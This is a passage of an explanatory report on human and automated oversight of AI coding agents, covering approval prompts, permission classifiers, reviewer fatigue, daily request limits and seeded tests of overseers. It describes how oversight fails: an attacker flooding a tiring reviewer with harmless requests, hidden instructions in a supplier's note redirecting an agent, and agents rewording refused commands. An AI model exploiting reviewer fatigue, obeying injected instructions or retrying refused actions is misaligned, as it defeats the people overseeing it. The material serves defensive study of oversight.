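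Wang and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary however good automated checks become. A check compares an action with what the user asked for, but requests are imprecise, and some of what the user wants isn't written down anywhere for a model to find. A person who writes a rule or approves an action expresses her intent directly. Wang and colleagues add that a model guarding another model may share its weaknesses, and that none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model's judgement alone.

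AmPermBench strongly supports the point about missing information, because adding one sentence about the user's limits helped far more than switching to a more powerful model. The more powerful model didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the new model refused to answer in the second stage and the program treats a refusal as a block.

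The evidence supports having people set limits, which is a different job from approving each action. Yang and colleagues supplied the missing intent once, before the work began. Clicking "Allow" expresses intent only if the person has understood the request, which few of the testers in Anthropic's trial seem to have done. Wang and colleagues accept that approval works badly at present and want designers to improve it. But their argument that direct expression of intent is more reliable holds much better for a rule like "read only this folder" than for the fortieth approval prompt of the day.

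Nobody has tested how well people would judge the AmPermBench actions. The user who asked for the clean-up might notice a colleague's files at once if the approval prompt named the files' owner. If it showed only file numbers, she could not tell whether the action matched her request, even though she knew what she wanted.

Automated checks can be deceived, and both Anthropic and OpenAI warn against treating theirs as a guarantee. This is a good reason to put firm limits around a check, but a weaker reason to replace it with a person, since people can be deceived too.

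The argument from industry practice has held up least well. Wang and colleagues treated the products' reliance on people as evidence that human participation works, but that reliance may only have reflected what companies knew how to build in April 2026. Four months later, Anthropic began making an automated check the default. Auto mode still involves the user, because it applies her rules before the classifier and returns to her after repeated blocks.

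Wang and colleagues suggest using models to find ambiguities before a task starts, while the user is still thinking about what she wants. The evidence supports this more than a prompt for every action, since Claude Code users push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents ask when the limits are unclear, though they didn't measure how often that would interrupt people. Auto mode, however, currently encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

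Users may also state their limits badly. A developer may not think to exclude her colleagues' files if she doesn't know they are in the folder. Yang and colleagues took the limits in their study from the answer key, so the limits were always correct and complete. No one has tested how well a check works when a limit is partly wrong.

For the login module, she could write, "Work only in the test environment, change only the login code, and delete only tables that you created for this task." Claude Code's classifier blocks actions that cross a boundary like this. But it rereads the boundary from the conversation at each check, and the message can be lost when the program condenses a long session. If an action must never happen, it is safer to set a "never" rule or, better, to withhold the access the agent would need to take it.

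An "ask" rule can keep a person involved at a chosen point, such as before the agent sends code to the shared repository. The rule matches the text of the command, so it may not trigger if the agent writes the same command slightly differently. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

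## Setting a realistic daily load

Even with good rules and an automated check, some requests will still reach the overseer. A team can work out how many she can handle by dividing the time she has by the time one informed decision takes, then lowering the result if it passes the point where catch rates are known to fall:

daily limit = the smaller of (seconds available ÷ seconds per decision) and the attention cap

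The number of requests she receives is

daily requests = agents × tool calls per agent × share passed on to her

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for teams that handle security alerts, estimates staff time in much the same way. It multiplies the number of alerts by the share that needs a person and the time each one takes.

Suppose one agent makes 400 tool calls a day and its overseer has 15 minutes a day to review them. Each decision takes her 33.2 seconds, the median for the most informative screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Reviewing every call would take 3.7 hours, and in 15 minutes she can review only 27. If an automated check sends her 2% of the calls, she gets eight requests a day and spends under five minutes on them.

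The attention cap doesn't affect this example. Testers in Anthropic's trial stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. A cap of 50 is therefore generous, and the testers' detection rate may start to fall much earlier.

Fifteen minutes is only about 3% of an eight-hour day, but the NIST employees rearranged their work to avoid logins that took less than four minutes. The allowance also leaves out the time she needs to get back to her own work. If that takes a minute after one request in three, each request takes an average of 53 seconds and the allowance covers 16 requests.

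The 2% is also an assumption. The quick first stage of Anthropic's check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which would send this overseer 34 requests a day and take 19 minutes. The two stages together flagged 0.4%, or fewer than two requests a day. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the sandbox left 7.2% needing approval, which would be 29 requests a day for this overseer.

### What the overseer would stop

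In 100 working days, the agent makes 40,000 tool calls, of which 40 are harmful at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The table assumes that an attentive overseer catches 75.8% of the harmful requests she sees, as participants did with the most informative screen. In the second row, her catch rate drops to about 22% after the first 50 requests each day, the same proportional drop as in Anthropic's trial.

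| Arrangement | Requests a day | Time a day | Harmful actions stopped, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything; attention never fades | 400 | 3.7 hours | 30 |
| Ask about everything; attention fades after 50 | 400 | 3.7 hours | 12 |
| Ask about 27 calls chosen at random | 27 | 15 minutes | 2 |
| Check passes on 8, including 83% of the harmful ones | 8 | 4.4 minutes | 25 |
| Check passes on 8 that are no riskier than the rest | 8 | 4.4 minutes | Fewer than 1 |

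An overseer who spends fifteen careful minutes on random calls achieves very little, because they see only 7% of what the agent does. They can achieve far more in five minutes if the check picks the right calls for them to review. The 83% figure comes from Anthropic's early figures for its own check, in which doubtful cases were hardly riskier than average. A check that sends the overseer only its doubtful cases may therefore do much worse.

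If the check in the fourth row blocked the eight requests itself, it would stop 33 harmful actions instead of 25. The overseer helps by correcting false alarms. Over the 100 days, she would see about 767 harmless requests and, at the approval rate in the experiment, approve about 658 of them. Asking her is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful action does less than about 80 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one. According to Anthropic, an agent that is wrongly blocked usually has to retry only once, so the check should block any action that could do serious damage.

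### Changing the assumptions

A lower base rate doesn't change the number of requests in this example, but it makes the work much less rewarding. At 1 in 100,000, the overseer in the fourth row would see a harmful request about once in 300 working days, after some 2,400 harmless ones. She would probably catch less than 75.8% of harmful requests. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that people's ability to detect malicious emails falls logarithmically as such emails become rarer. At 1 in 100, by contrast, the agent would attempt four harmful actions a day, and the team should restrict it or stop using it rather than have someone review its requests.

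Decision times vary even more than the experiments on approval screens suggest. Participants who had to allow or refuse every action in Yan's simulated day took 142.1 seconds for 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that junior security analysts spend about 10 minutes on each alert that needs a manual investigation.

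| Kind of decision | Time each | Number in 15 minutes | Time for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in Yan's simulation | 7.9 s | 114 | 53 minutes |
| Conventional prompt | 16.3 s | 55 | 1.8 hours |
| Assembled consequence | 33.2 s | 27 | 3.7 hours |
| Full log | 38.6 s | 23 | 4.3 hours |
| Security alert investigated by hand | 10 min | 1 | 67 hours |

In the first two rows, the overseer reaches the attention cap of 50 before running out of time. If every request were equally risky, reviewing 50 conventional prompts at a 45% catch rate would stop slightly more harm than reviewing 27 of the slower ones. But an overseer who gets only eight requests has time to use the slower screen for all of them, so hurrying has no benefit.

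One difficult request can use up most of the allowance, which a team will miss if it plans with median times alone. If seven of the eight requests take 33.2 seconds each and the last needs a 10-minute investigation, the total is about 14 minutes.

The load grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the overseer's limit stays the same. Three agents like this one would send her 24 requests and take about 13 minutes, or 21 including the time to resume her own work. Ten would send 80 requests and take 44 minutes, well past the cap. To keep ten agents to 25 requests a day, the check could send her only about 0.6% of their calls. Several people could also share the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, but their position paper didn't test how often people should swap.

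### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

More requests can also make oversight worse, according to a simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. It assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, C, and then declines steadily. After ℓ reviews, the chance that she stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 20 reviews over it at her 45th review, so her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. It falls to 0.2 by the 65th review and stays there.

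Turan applied this curve to 125 coding-agent actions. A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, scored each action for risk, and a simulated reviewer saw those above a threshold. With C = 25, the safest threshold sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Lowering the threshold lets the reviewer catch dangerous actions that the guard would have allowed, but it also adds harmless actions that tire the reviewer. Beyond some point, the added fatigue causes more misses than the extra review prevents.

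The simulation had no human participants. Turan chose the fatigue curve's shape, slope and floor, and says so clearly. If every review beyond C is assumed to tire the reviewer, and the guard can recognise some of the harmless actions, the simulation is almost certain to show that she should not review everything. The result is therefore a consequence of the assumed curve, not evidence of how people behave.

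The numbers don't transfer to ordinary work either. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, and the set was deliberately difficult. Real people also start well below perfect reliability. At 50 reviews, the formula gives 50%, while Anthropic's testers were at about 5%. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe.

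*Approve What, Exactly?* also assumes fatigue in its simulations, and the ranking of its approval policies changed when the researchers changed the fatigue settings. A team could use such a model to see which of its assumptions matter, but not to choose a percentage.

The formula suggests that the order of requests matters. If the reviewer with C = 25 saw all 125 actions, with the 83 dangerous ones first, only about 37% of the dangerous ones would get through, fewer than under Turan's safest threshold. No real system could sort the actions perfectly, but a rough ranking by risk would show her more of the dangerous ones while she was fresh.

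An attacker can exploit the same weakness by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, a guard that referred 88% of routine actions would send her 44 of 50 harmless requests. A malicious request arriving next would be her 45th review and would have a 40% chance of getting through. A guard that referred only 26% of routine actions kept the attacker's chance at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

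Once she reaches the daily limit, the system should therefore hold or refuse further requests. If the agent could act freely after the 27th request, an attacker would only have to use up the first 27. *Approve What, Exactly?* also considers limiting the rate of requests, showing one at a time and locking the agent out after several refusals. These measures give an attacker fewer chances, but the person reviewing the remaining requests can still make mistakes.

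### Alert loads in security operations centres

Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, already receive far more alerts than anyone could read. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one centre where tools produced 115 million network alerts over four years, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. At 33.2 seconds each, even 24,000 alerts would take 28 people eight hours.

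About 0.01% of those alerts related to a successful attack. Another 27% related to failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, in which a detection rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate business reason. An agent's request to delete a folder of temporary files is similar, because it correctly matches a rule about deletions but gives the overseer nothing to stop.

Most centres filter alerts before an analyst sees them. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company where filtering reduced thousands of alerts a day to hundreds that needed a person (the abstract's figures are about ten times higher). Each serious alert took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes, so one person working eight hours without a break could finish 24 to 48.

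Many alerts therefore go unanswered. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) quotes a security vendor's 2023 survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which analysts ignored 62% of alerts. The vendor may benefit from reporting a high figure because it sells products that promise to reduce this load, but the figure from the other study is close.

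These loads show what happens without a limit, and they shouldn't be a target for agent oversight. An overwhelmed analyst can leave an alert unread because it usually reports something that has already happened, but a permission prompt holds up the agent until somebody answers, so an overwhelmed overseer is more likely to approve it. Analysts also get more chances to catch an attack. Yang, Chen and colleagues' records include 11 successful attacks during the four years, with about 1,000 related alerts for each, whereas an agent's harmful action may appear in a single request.

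Some of the remedies also apply to agent oversight. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules created significantly more work when they reported the same event repeatedly or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Likewise, when an agent retries a refused command with slightly different wording, the reviewer should receive one request with a count of the attempts.

A team can also shorten each decision by gathering the evidence in advance. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's operations centre, where two of them worked as analysts. Analysts spent much of a shift copying details from one browser tab to another, and only a small part of it making the judgement itself. The researchers built an AI assistant that looked up the evidence and drafted a report but left the decision to the analyst. It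 saved the people who used it most an estimated 30% to 50% of the time per case.

The true saving could be smaller than that estimate, because it compares measured times with analysts' own reports of how long the manual work took, and because analysts chose when to use the assistant. Analysts reused the assistant's output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues attribute this to evidence that was easy to verify, but analysts who had stopped checking the output would also have reused it.

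### Batching, checkpoints and plan review

The timing of requests also affects how much work they cause. A system can batch requests so that the overseer answers several together. If 27 requests arrive separately and she needs a minute to resume her work after one in three of them, she loses nine minutes. With three batches of nine, she would lose at most three minutes.

Batching also lets the software put the riskiest requests first and show related ones side by side. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* reports arguments that grouping alerts reduces analysts' workload and reveals threats they would miss if they viewed alerts one at a time. Grouping could likewise help a reviewer notice that an agent copied raw invoice rows in one step and asked to email them in another, though none of these studies tested it on agents.

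The main drawback of batching is delay. With three evenly spaced batches in an eight-hour day, a request would wait 80 minutes on average, so batching suits agents that can do other work in the meantime. A batch of near-identical requests also tempts the overseer to approve them all at once, and she may pay no more attention to the ninth than if they had arrived separately.

Checkpoints pause the agent at chosen moments so that somebody can review the latest stretch of work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated their placement as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people use agents and found that when a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. Frequent checks keep that search short but take time themselves. If each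 step succeeds with probability p, the chance that something has gone wrong after n steps is

1 − pⁿ

If each step independently has a probability p = 0.9 of being correct, the chance of at least one error is 34% after four steps and 65% after ten. Zhou and colleagues' model combines these chances with the time needed for checking, searching and redoing to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. In one five-step example, once the user has confirmed the third step, the last two steps run together before the final check.

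The researchers compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. The benefit depended on when the agent made its mistake. Tasks took about 29% less time if the error came early, hardly less if it came in the middle, and 4.5% more if it came late.

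These results support checking early in a long task, when a misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. They provide much less evidence about rare harm, because the simulated agents had error rates of 7% to 12.5% per step and six of each person's seven trials contained an error. The model also measures only time, on the assumption that the agent can redo a mistaken step. That assumption is wrong for an email that has already gone to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

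In plan review, the user approves a plan at the start instead of approving each step, so one decision can cover hundreds of tool calls. Wang and colleagues describe systems that work this way, including the coding agent Devin. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for permission prompts, but this figure doesn't show how often they catch dangerous plans. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design or want a smaller change, and nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

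A plan also can't include what the agent decides later. The invoice agent could have presented a harmless plan before it read the supplier's note with hidden instructions. Since some developers assume the agent has followed its plan, the software should turn an approved plan into enforced limits and ask for approval again when the agent tries to exceed them.

For most long tasks, plan review seems the best place to start, because it takes one decision and reviewers scrutinize plans most closely. The team could then add a checkpoint early in the work, batch requests that can wait, and reserve immediate prompts for irreversible actions. No study has compared this combination with each method used alone.

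### A provisional range

No study has established a universal safe number of daily requests. The right number depends on how hard the decisions are, how well the system selects them, and what else the overseer has to do. A team could start by allowing each overseer 10 to 25 requests a day across all her agents.

The lower figure leaves room for one difficult case, since nine decisions of 33.2 seconds and one 10-minute investigation take 15 minutes. The upper figure is about as many decisions as fit into 15 minutes if all of them are straightforward and she loses no time resuming her work. In the three-week phone experiment, the odds of refusing a risky app had halved after a similar number of warnings, about 26, when the warnings always looked the same.

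This evidence is thin. The 33.2 seconds comes from volunteers who made only 12 decisions each, the 10 minutes from security analysts, and the 26 warnings from students installing apps. Anthropic's trial gives a firmer reason to stay well below 50, but it can't show that 25 is safe, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Fewer than ten requests a day is fine if the system selects them well. If a team can't get below 25, it should restrict what its agents can access, run fewer of them or share the requests among more people. Asking the overseer to read faster would nominally meet the limit, but she would catch fewer problems.

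## Testing and training overseers

A daily limit gives the overseer time to read each request, but the team still has to find out whether she stops the harmful ones. Her approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, and it can't answer that question. Suppose she approves 97% of 1,000 requests. If 30 were harmful and she refused exactly those 30, she was perfect. If she refused 30 at random, she probably stopped one harmful request and let 29 through. The approval rate is the same in both cases because it mixes several things:

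refusal rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

An overseer's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests she refuses. If she refuses 30 of 1,000 requests and only one of the 1,000 is harmful, at least 29 of her refusals are false alarms, however alert she is. At that base rate, a 3% refusal rate mostly measures how often people want something done differently.

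Claude Code users approve 97% of the commands they are prompted about but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The contrast is suggestive, but users who checked both with equal care would produce the same figures if 3% of commands and 39% of plans were unsatisfactory. To find out whether users read commands less carefully than plans, a researcher would have to put known faults in both and compare how often users catch them.

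Counting refusals is also a poor way to judge an automated check. Anthropic reports that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't measure whether the blocked actions should have been blocked.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This test is fair only over a long period, because if 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, an overseer has an 82% chance of seeing none among her first 200. Many refusals don't prove good oversight either, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates.

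Approval rates are more useful for comparing people who face similar requests. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in an AI coding tool used by 55 programming students, such as one that made a counter go down instead of up. Students who accepted more suggestions also accepted more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is the maximum). Part of this correlation is automatic, because each planted error a student accepted also counted as an accepted suggestion. Still, it may be worth reviewing the decisions of an overseer who approves far more than colleagues doing the same work.

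### Separating judgement from caution

A team that knows which requests were harmful can use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. It separates how well someone tells harmful requests from harmless ones (d′, pronounced "d prime") from how readily she refuses anything (the criterion, c). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people checking AI-assisted work. For an overseer they become

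d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 3% each, which gives a d′ of zero. A positive c means the overseer leans towards approving.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval screens, participants refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 harmless ones with the conventional prompt. This gives d′ = z(0.45) − z(0.083) = −0.13 + 1.38, or about 1.26.

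| Screen | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Assembled consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

From the first screen to the last, d′ rises and c falls, so both better judgement and greater caution contribute to the 31-point rise in the catch rate. Their shares can be roughly estimated from the formulas. If people with the conventional prompt had refused 14.2% of harmless requests through greater caution alone, they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones. Greater caution therefore accounts for about 12 points of the rise, and better judgement for the other 19.

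The difference in d′ between the first and last screens is uncertain. Its 95% interval would run from just below zero to about 1.1 if all the decisions were independent, but each person made 12 decisions, so the true uncertainty is larger.

More caution is not always better. The best threshold for refusing depends on the base rate and on what each kind of mistake costs compared with the right decision:

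threshold = (share harmless ÷ share harmful) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a bad approval)

An overseer should compare how likely she would be to see the evidence in front of her if the request were harmful with how likely she would be to see it if the request were harmless. She should refuse when the ratio of the first to the second reaches a threshold, which is the prior odds that a request is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a wrong refusal and divided by the cost of a wrong approval. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a wrong refusal costs $5. For a small edit that could do $20 of damage, the threshold is about 250, so she should approve unless the evidence of harm is overwhelming. For an action that could do $100,000 of damage, it is about 0.05, so she should refuse even if the evidence moderately favours approval. A manager who sets the same target approval rate for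 both will push her towards the wrong decision on at least one.

### Running a seeded test safely

Outside an experiment, a team can estimate the catch rate with seeded tests, which airports have long used. Real weapons are so rare in luggage that many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this method and that airports also use it to find screeners who miss too many threats. They warn that unrealistic images could make it less effective.

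*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar test for people who approve an agent's actions. Reviewers see harmless but materially wrong proposals, and the software blocks each one before it can have any effect. Approving the command in Anthropic's trial was equally harmless. A team could run a test like this:

1. Several people separately judge a draft request, and the team keeps it only if all of them would refuse it.
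2. The program that surrounds the agent pauses the agent's real request and shows the imitation in the usual prompt.
3. Neither button is connected to anything. The imitation contains no working password, and approving it runs no command.
4. The program records the decision, the time it took and how many prompts the overseer had already answered that day.
5. It tells her at once that this was a test, then shows the real request as a new prompt.

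The first step matters because people may disagree about risk, as the simulated reviewers in Turan's study did. An overseer who approves a debatable request may simply judge its risk differently.

Clear cases can still vary greatly in difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one coding task and 8% in another. If a team uses easy tests in March and hard ones in June, the catch rate will fall even if nobody has become less careful. The team should choose tests at random from a fixed pool and keep some in reserve. When Anthropic tested its automated check, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared one set of attacks to help strengthen the check and held back another for retesting, so Anthropic couldn't raise the retest score just by tuning the check to familiar examples.

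Tests should also resemble the requests that reach the overseer. If an automated check already blocks every attempt to delete a database, her skill at spotting such attempts matters little. Harmful requests that the check has missed before make better tests.

Even a harmless test can disrupt work. One company that ran simulated phishing had to cancel a fake email from its chief executive because it confused staff. Anyone who might respond to an alarm should be able to look up whether a request is a test, and the team should pause testing during a real incident.

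### How many tests a team needs

If an overseer stops 16 of 20 seeded harmful requests, her measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. She could be missing about 42% of harmful requests or about 8%.

| Tests stopped | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

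An overseer tested once a week takes almost five months to complete 20 tests, and by then the agent and the overseer's work may both have changed. Testing ten overseers weekly produces 20 results in two weeks, enough for a rough team average but not for judging any one overseer. Comparisons require many more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80% after introducing a new screen, a team needs about 80 tests before the change and 80 after it.

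A perfect score on a small sample also needs correcting, because an overseer who stops all 20 tests would have an infinite d′. The usual correction adds half a catch to her score and one test to the total, which gives 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. To calculate d′, the team also needs her false-alarm rate, which it can estimate by having somebody check a sample of the real requests she refused and approved.

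Seeded requests count towards the oversight load. One a day would use a tenth of a daily allowance of ten requests. One a week takes little time but greatly increases how often the overseer sees a harmful request, real or simulated. If she receives 100 real requests a week and one in 1,000 is harmful, a weekly test raises the apparent base rate of harmful requests from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

Regular tests probably help an overseer stay alert, but the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue. She will also see about ten simulated dangers for every real one, and may conclude that anything alarming is a test. To learn how people perform without regular tests, a team can use each person's result on their first test, before they have learned what to expect.

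### What simulated phishing has shown

Companies already run seeded tests on a large scale by sending employees simulated phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link usually lands on a page that explains the warning signs, a method called embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study of this method at a company that sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company randomly assigned the employees to 12 groups, which differed in whether the emails carried a warning, whether people who fell for one saw a training page, and what feedback people received when they reported one.

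Training made employees more likely to fall for the simulated phishing emails. Those in the training groups took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, in response to about 4.6% of the emails, compared with 3.7% in the groups without training. Reading the training page was optional. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, which suggests one reason for the result. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

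Warnings on the emails worked far better. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, while equally large groups clicked 1,427 times with a short warning and 1,289 times with a detailed one. The company put these warnings only on its own simulated emails, so some of the benefit may have come from employees learning to associate the warnings with tests.

A trial published in 2025 found that phishing training helped slightly. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of simulated phishing among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Four randomly chosen groups received different kinds of training when they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the fifth. The choice of email mattered much more, as failure rates ranged from 1.8% for a fake password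 notice to 30.8% for a fake change to vacation policy. Without a control group, a company that sent easier emails later in the year would have credited its training with the improvement.

More than half of the training sessions lasted under 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Each email trained only the employees who clicked on it, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. The average effect of 1.7 points includes employees who never saw a training page, so the effect on those who did could be larger.

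*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined what people did after failing a phishing test, using records of 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university staff. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences and earlier behaviour, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everybody who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click. The researchers suspect that people grow bolder when a mistake has no consequences.

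### The case for training

Interactive training looks more promising. Among employees whom Ho and colleagues assigned to interactive exercises, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of failing later. Employees who completed a static page did no better than those who left it unfinished, which counts against the explanation that people who complete training may be more careful to begin with. Employees who completed several static pages did worse with each one, perhaps because only people who keep failing are shown several.

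The content of the page may matter too. In the university records, the increase in clicking almost disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious emails and either appealed to emotion or offered a simple rule of thumb. The university didn't assign these features at random, so other differences between the campaigns could explain the result.

Reminders may work as well as training. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that embedded training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for future failures.

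*Looks Fine to Me* offers the most encouraging evidence about agents. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately, though they didn't check more often. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Any alertness after a failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The one-in-11 result comes from only six people.

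### What carries over to agents

The phishing results apply only partly to agent overseers. An employee can pass a phishing test by never opening the email, but an overseer has to answer a prompt, so a seeded request measures her judgement more directly. Embedded training would also reach more of the people who need it. Only about 10% of employees failed a typical phishing test, while 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

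Overseers of AI agents are likely to develop the same false sense of security. If an overseer approves a test command and sees only "This was a test, no harm done", she may learn that somebody is protecting her from bad approvals. It would be safer to tell her what the command would have destroyed and which detail revealed the danger. This feedback should take a few seconds to read, since people are unlikely to study a long page while an agent is waiting. Nobody has tested either kind of message on agent overseers.

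Tests should cover several kinds of danger. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked on a phishing email were especially likely to click again when the next one used the same persuasive tricks, so the weakness seems partly specific to the trick. Similarly, an overseer who learns to spot destructive commands may still approve an action that leaks data.

The success of the short email warning suggests that a team with a poor catch rate should improve the prompt or remove the agent's access before sending anyone on a course. The prompt could also include a button for reporting requests that an overseer finds odd but can't judge, with the action on hold until someone replies. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees given a simple reporting button kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months, and those told they had been right reported more.

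Both randomised phishing trials also kept their results out of personnel decisions. UC San Diego Health told employees that failures would not affect their jobs, and the company in the earlier study said it would not use the data to assess performance. People who oversee AI agents need the same promise, because 20 tests per person are too few for a manager to reliably tell a careless overseer from an unlucky one.

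### Warning signs between tests

Seeded tests are too infrequent to catch every change, so a team should also watch its logs.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals faster than anyone could read the request | The overseer didn't read it this time | Whether slower decisions were careful |
| More sessions in bypass mode | People are avoiding the prompts | Whether those sessions ran somewhere safe |
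| Broader standing rules | The agent can do more without asking | Whether it has used the extra access, or misused it |
| Refusals that the overseer later reverses | The request was unclear, or the refusal was a false alarm | Whether she was right to change her mind |
| A change in someone's approval rate | Her requests or her behaviour have changed | Which of the two changed |

Decision times are a weak guide to whether overseers catch errors, although software records them automatically. In a study by Hutchison and colleagues, students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted only slightly fewer of the planted errors (a correlation of −0.26). In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time went on fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time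 not typing when they caught the defect, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats a lack of activity as inattention could therefore flag careful reviewers.

When an overseer approves requests quickly, the team should look at which ones. If they are nearly all test runs in an isolated copy of the project, a standing rule should replace the prompt. If they include emails to customers, the team should aim its next seeded tests at those. A minimum decision time would be a poor response, since the overseer can wait it out without reading the request.

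When an overseer refuses an agent's request and later approves it, somebody has to check what she learned in between. She may have refused to let the agent install a library, then sensibly approved it an hour later after learning that the project needs it. Or she may have given in because the agent had asked four times. Both cases appear in the log as a refusal followed by an approval.

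## Dividing responsibility when oversight fails

If an overseer gives in to an agent's fourth request and the action does damage, the log will show her name beside the approval, and her employer may conclude that she was careless. Security departments reasoned similarly about passwords until Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, asked people why they broke the rules. They collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire, about half from a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm.

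Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month. Others used numbered series such as name1, name2 and name3, then mixed up the numbers and had to write those down too. Another employee thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. This appalled the security department, but companies rarely told employees how to choose a secure password.

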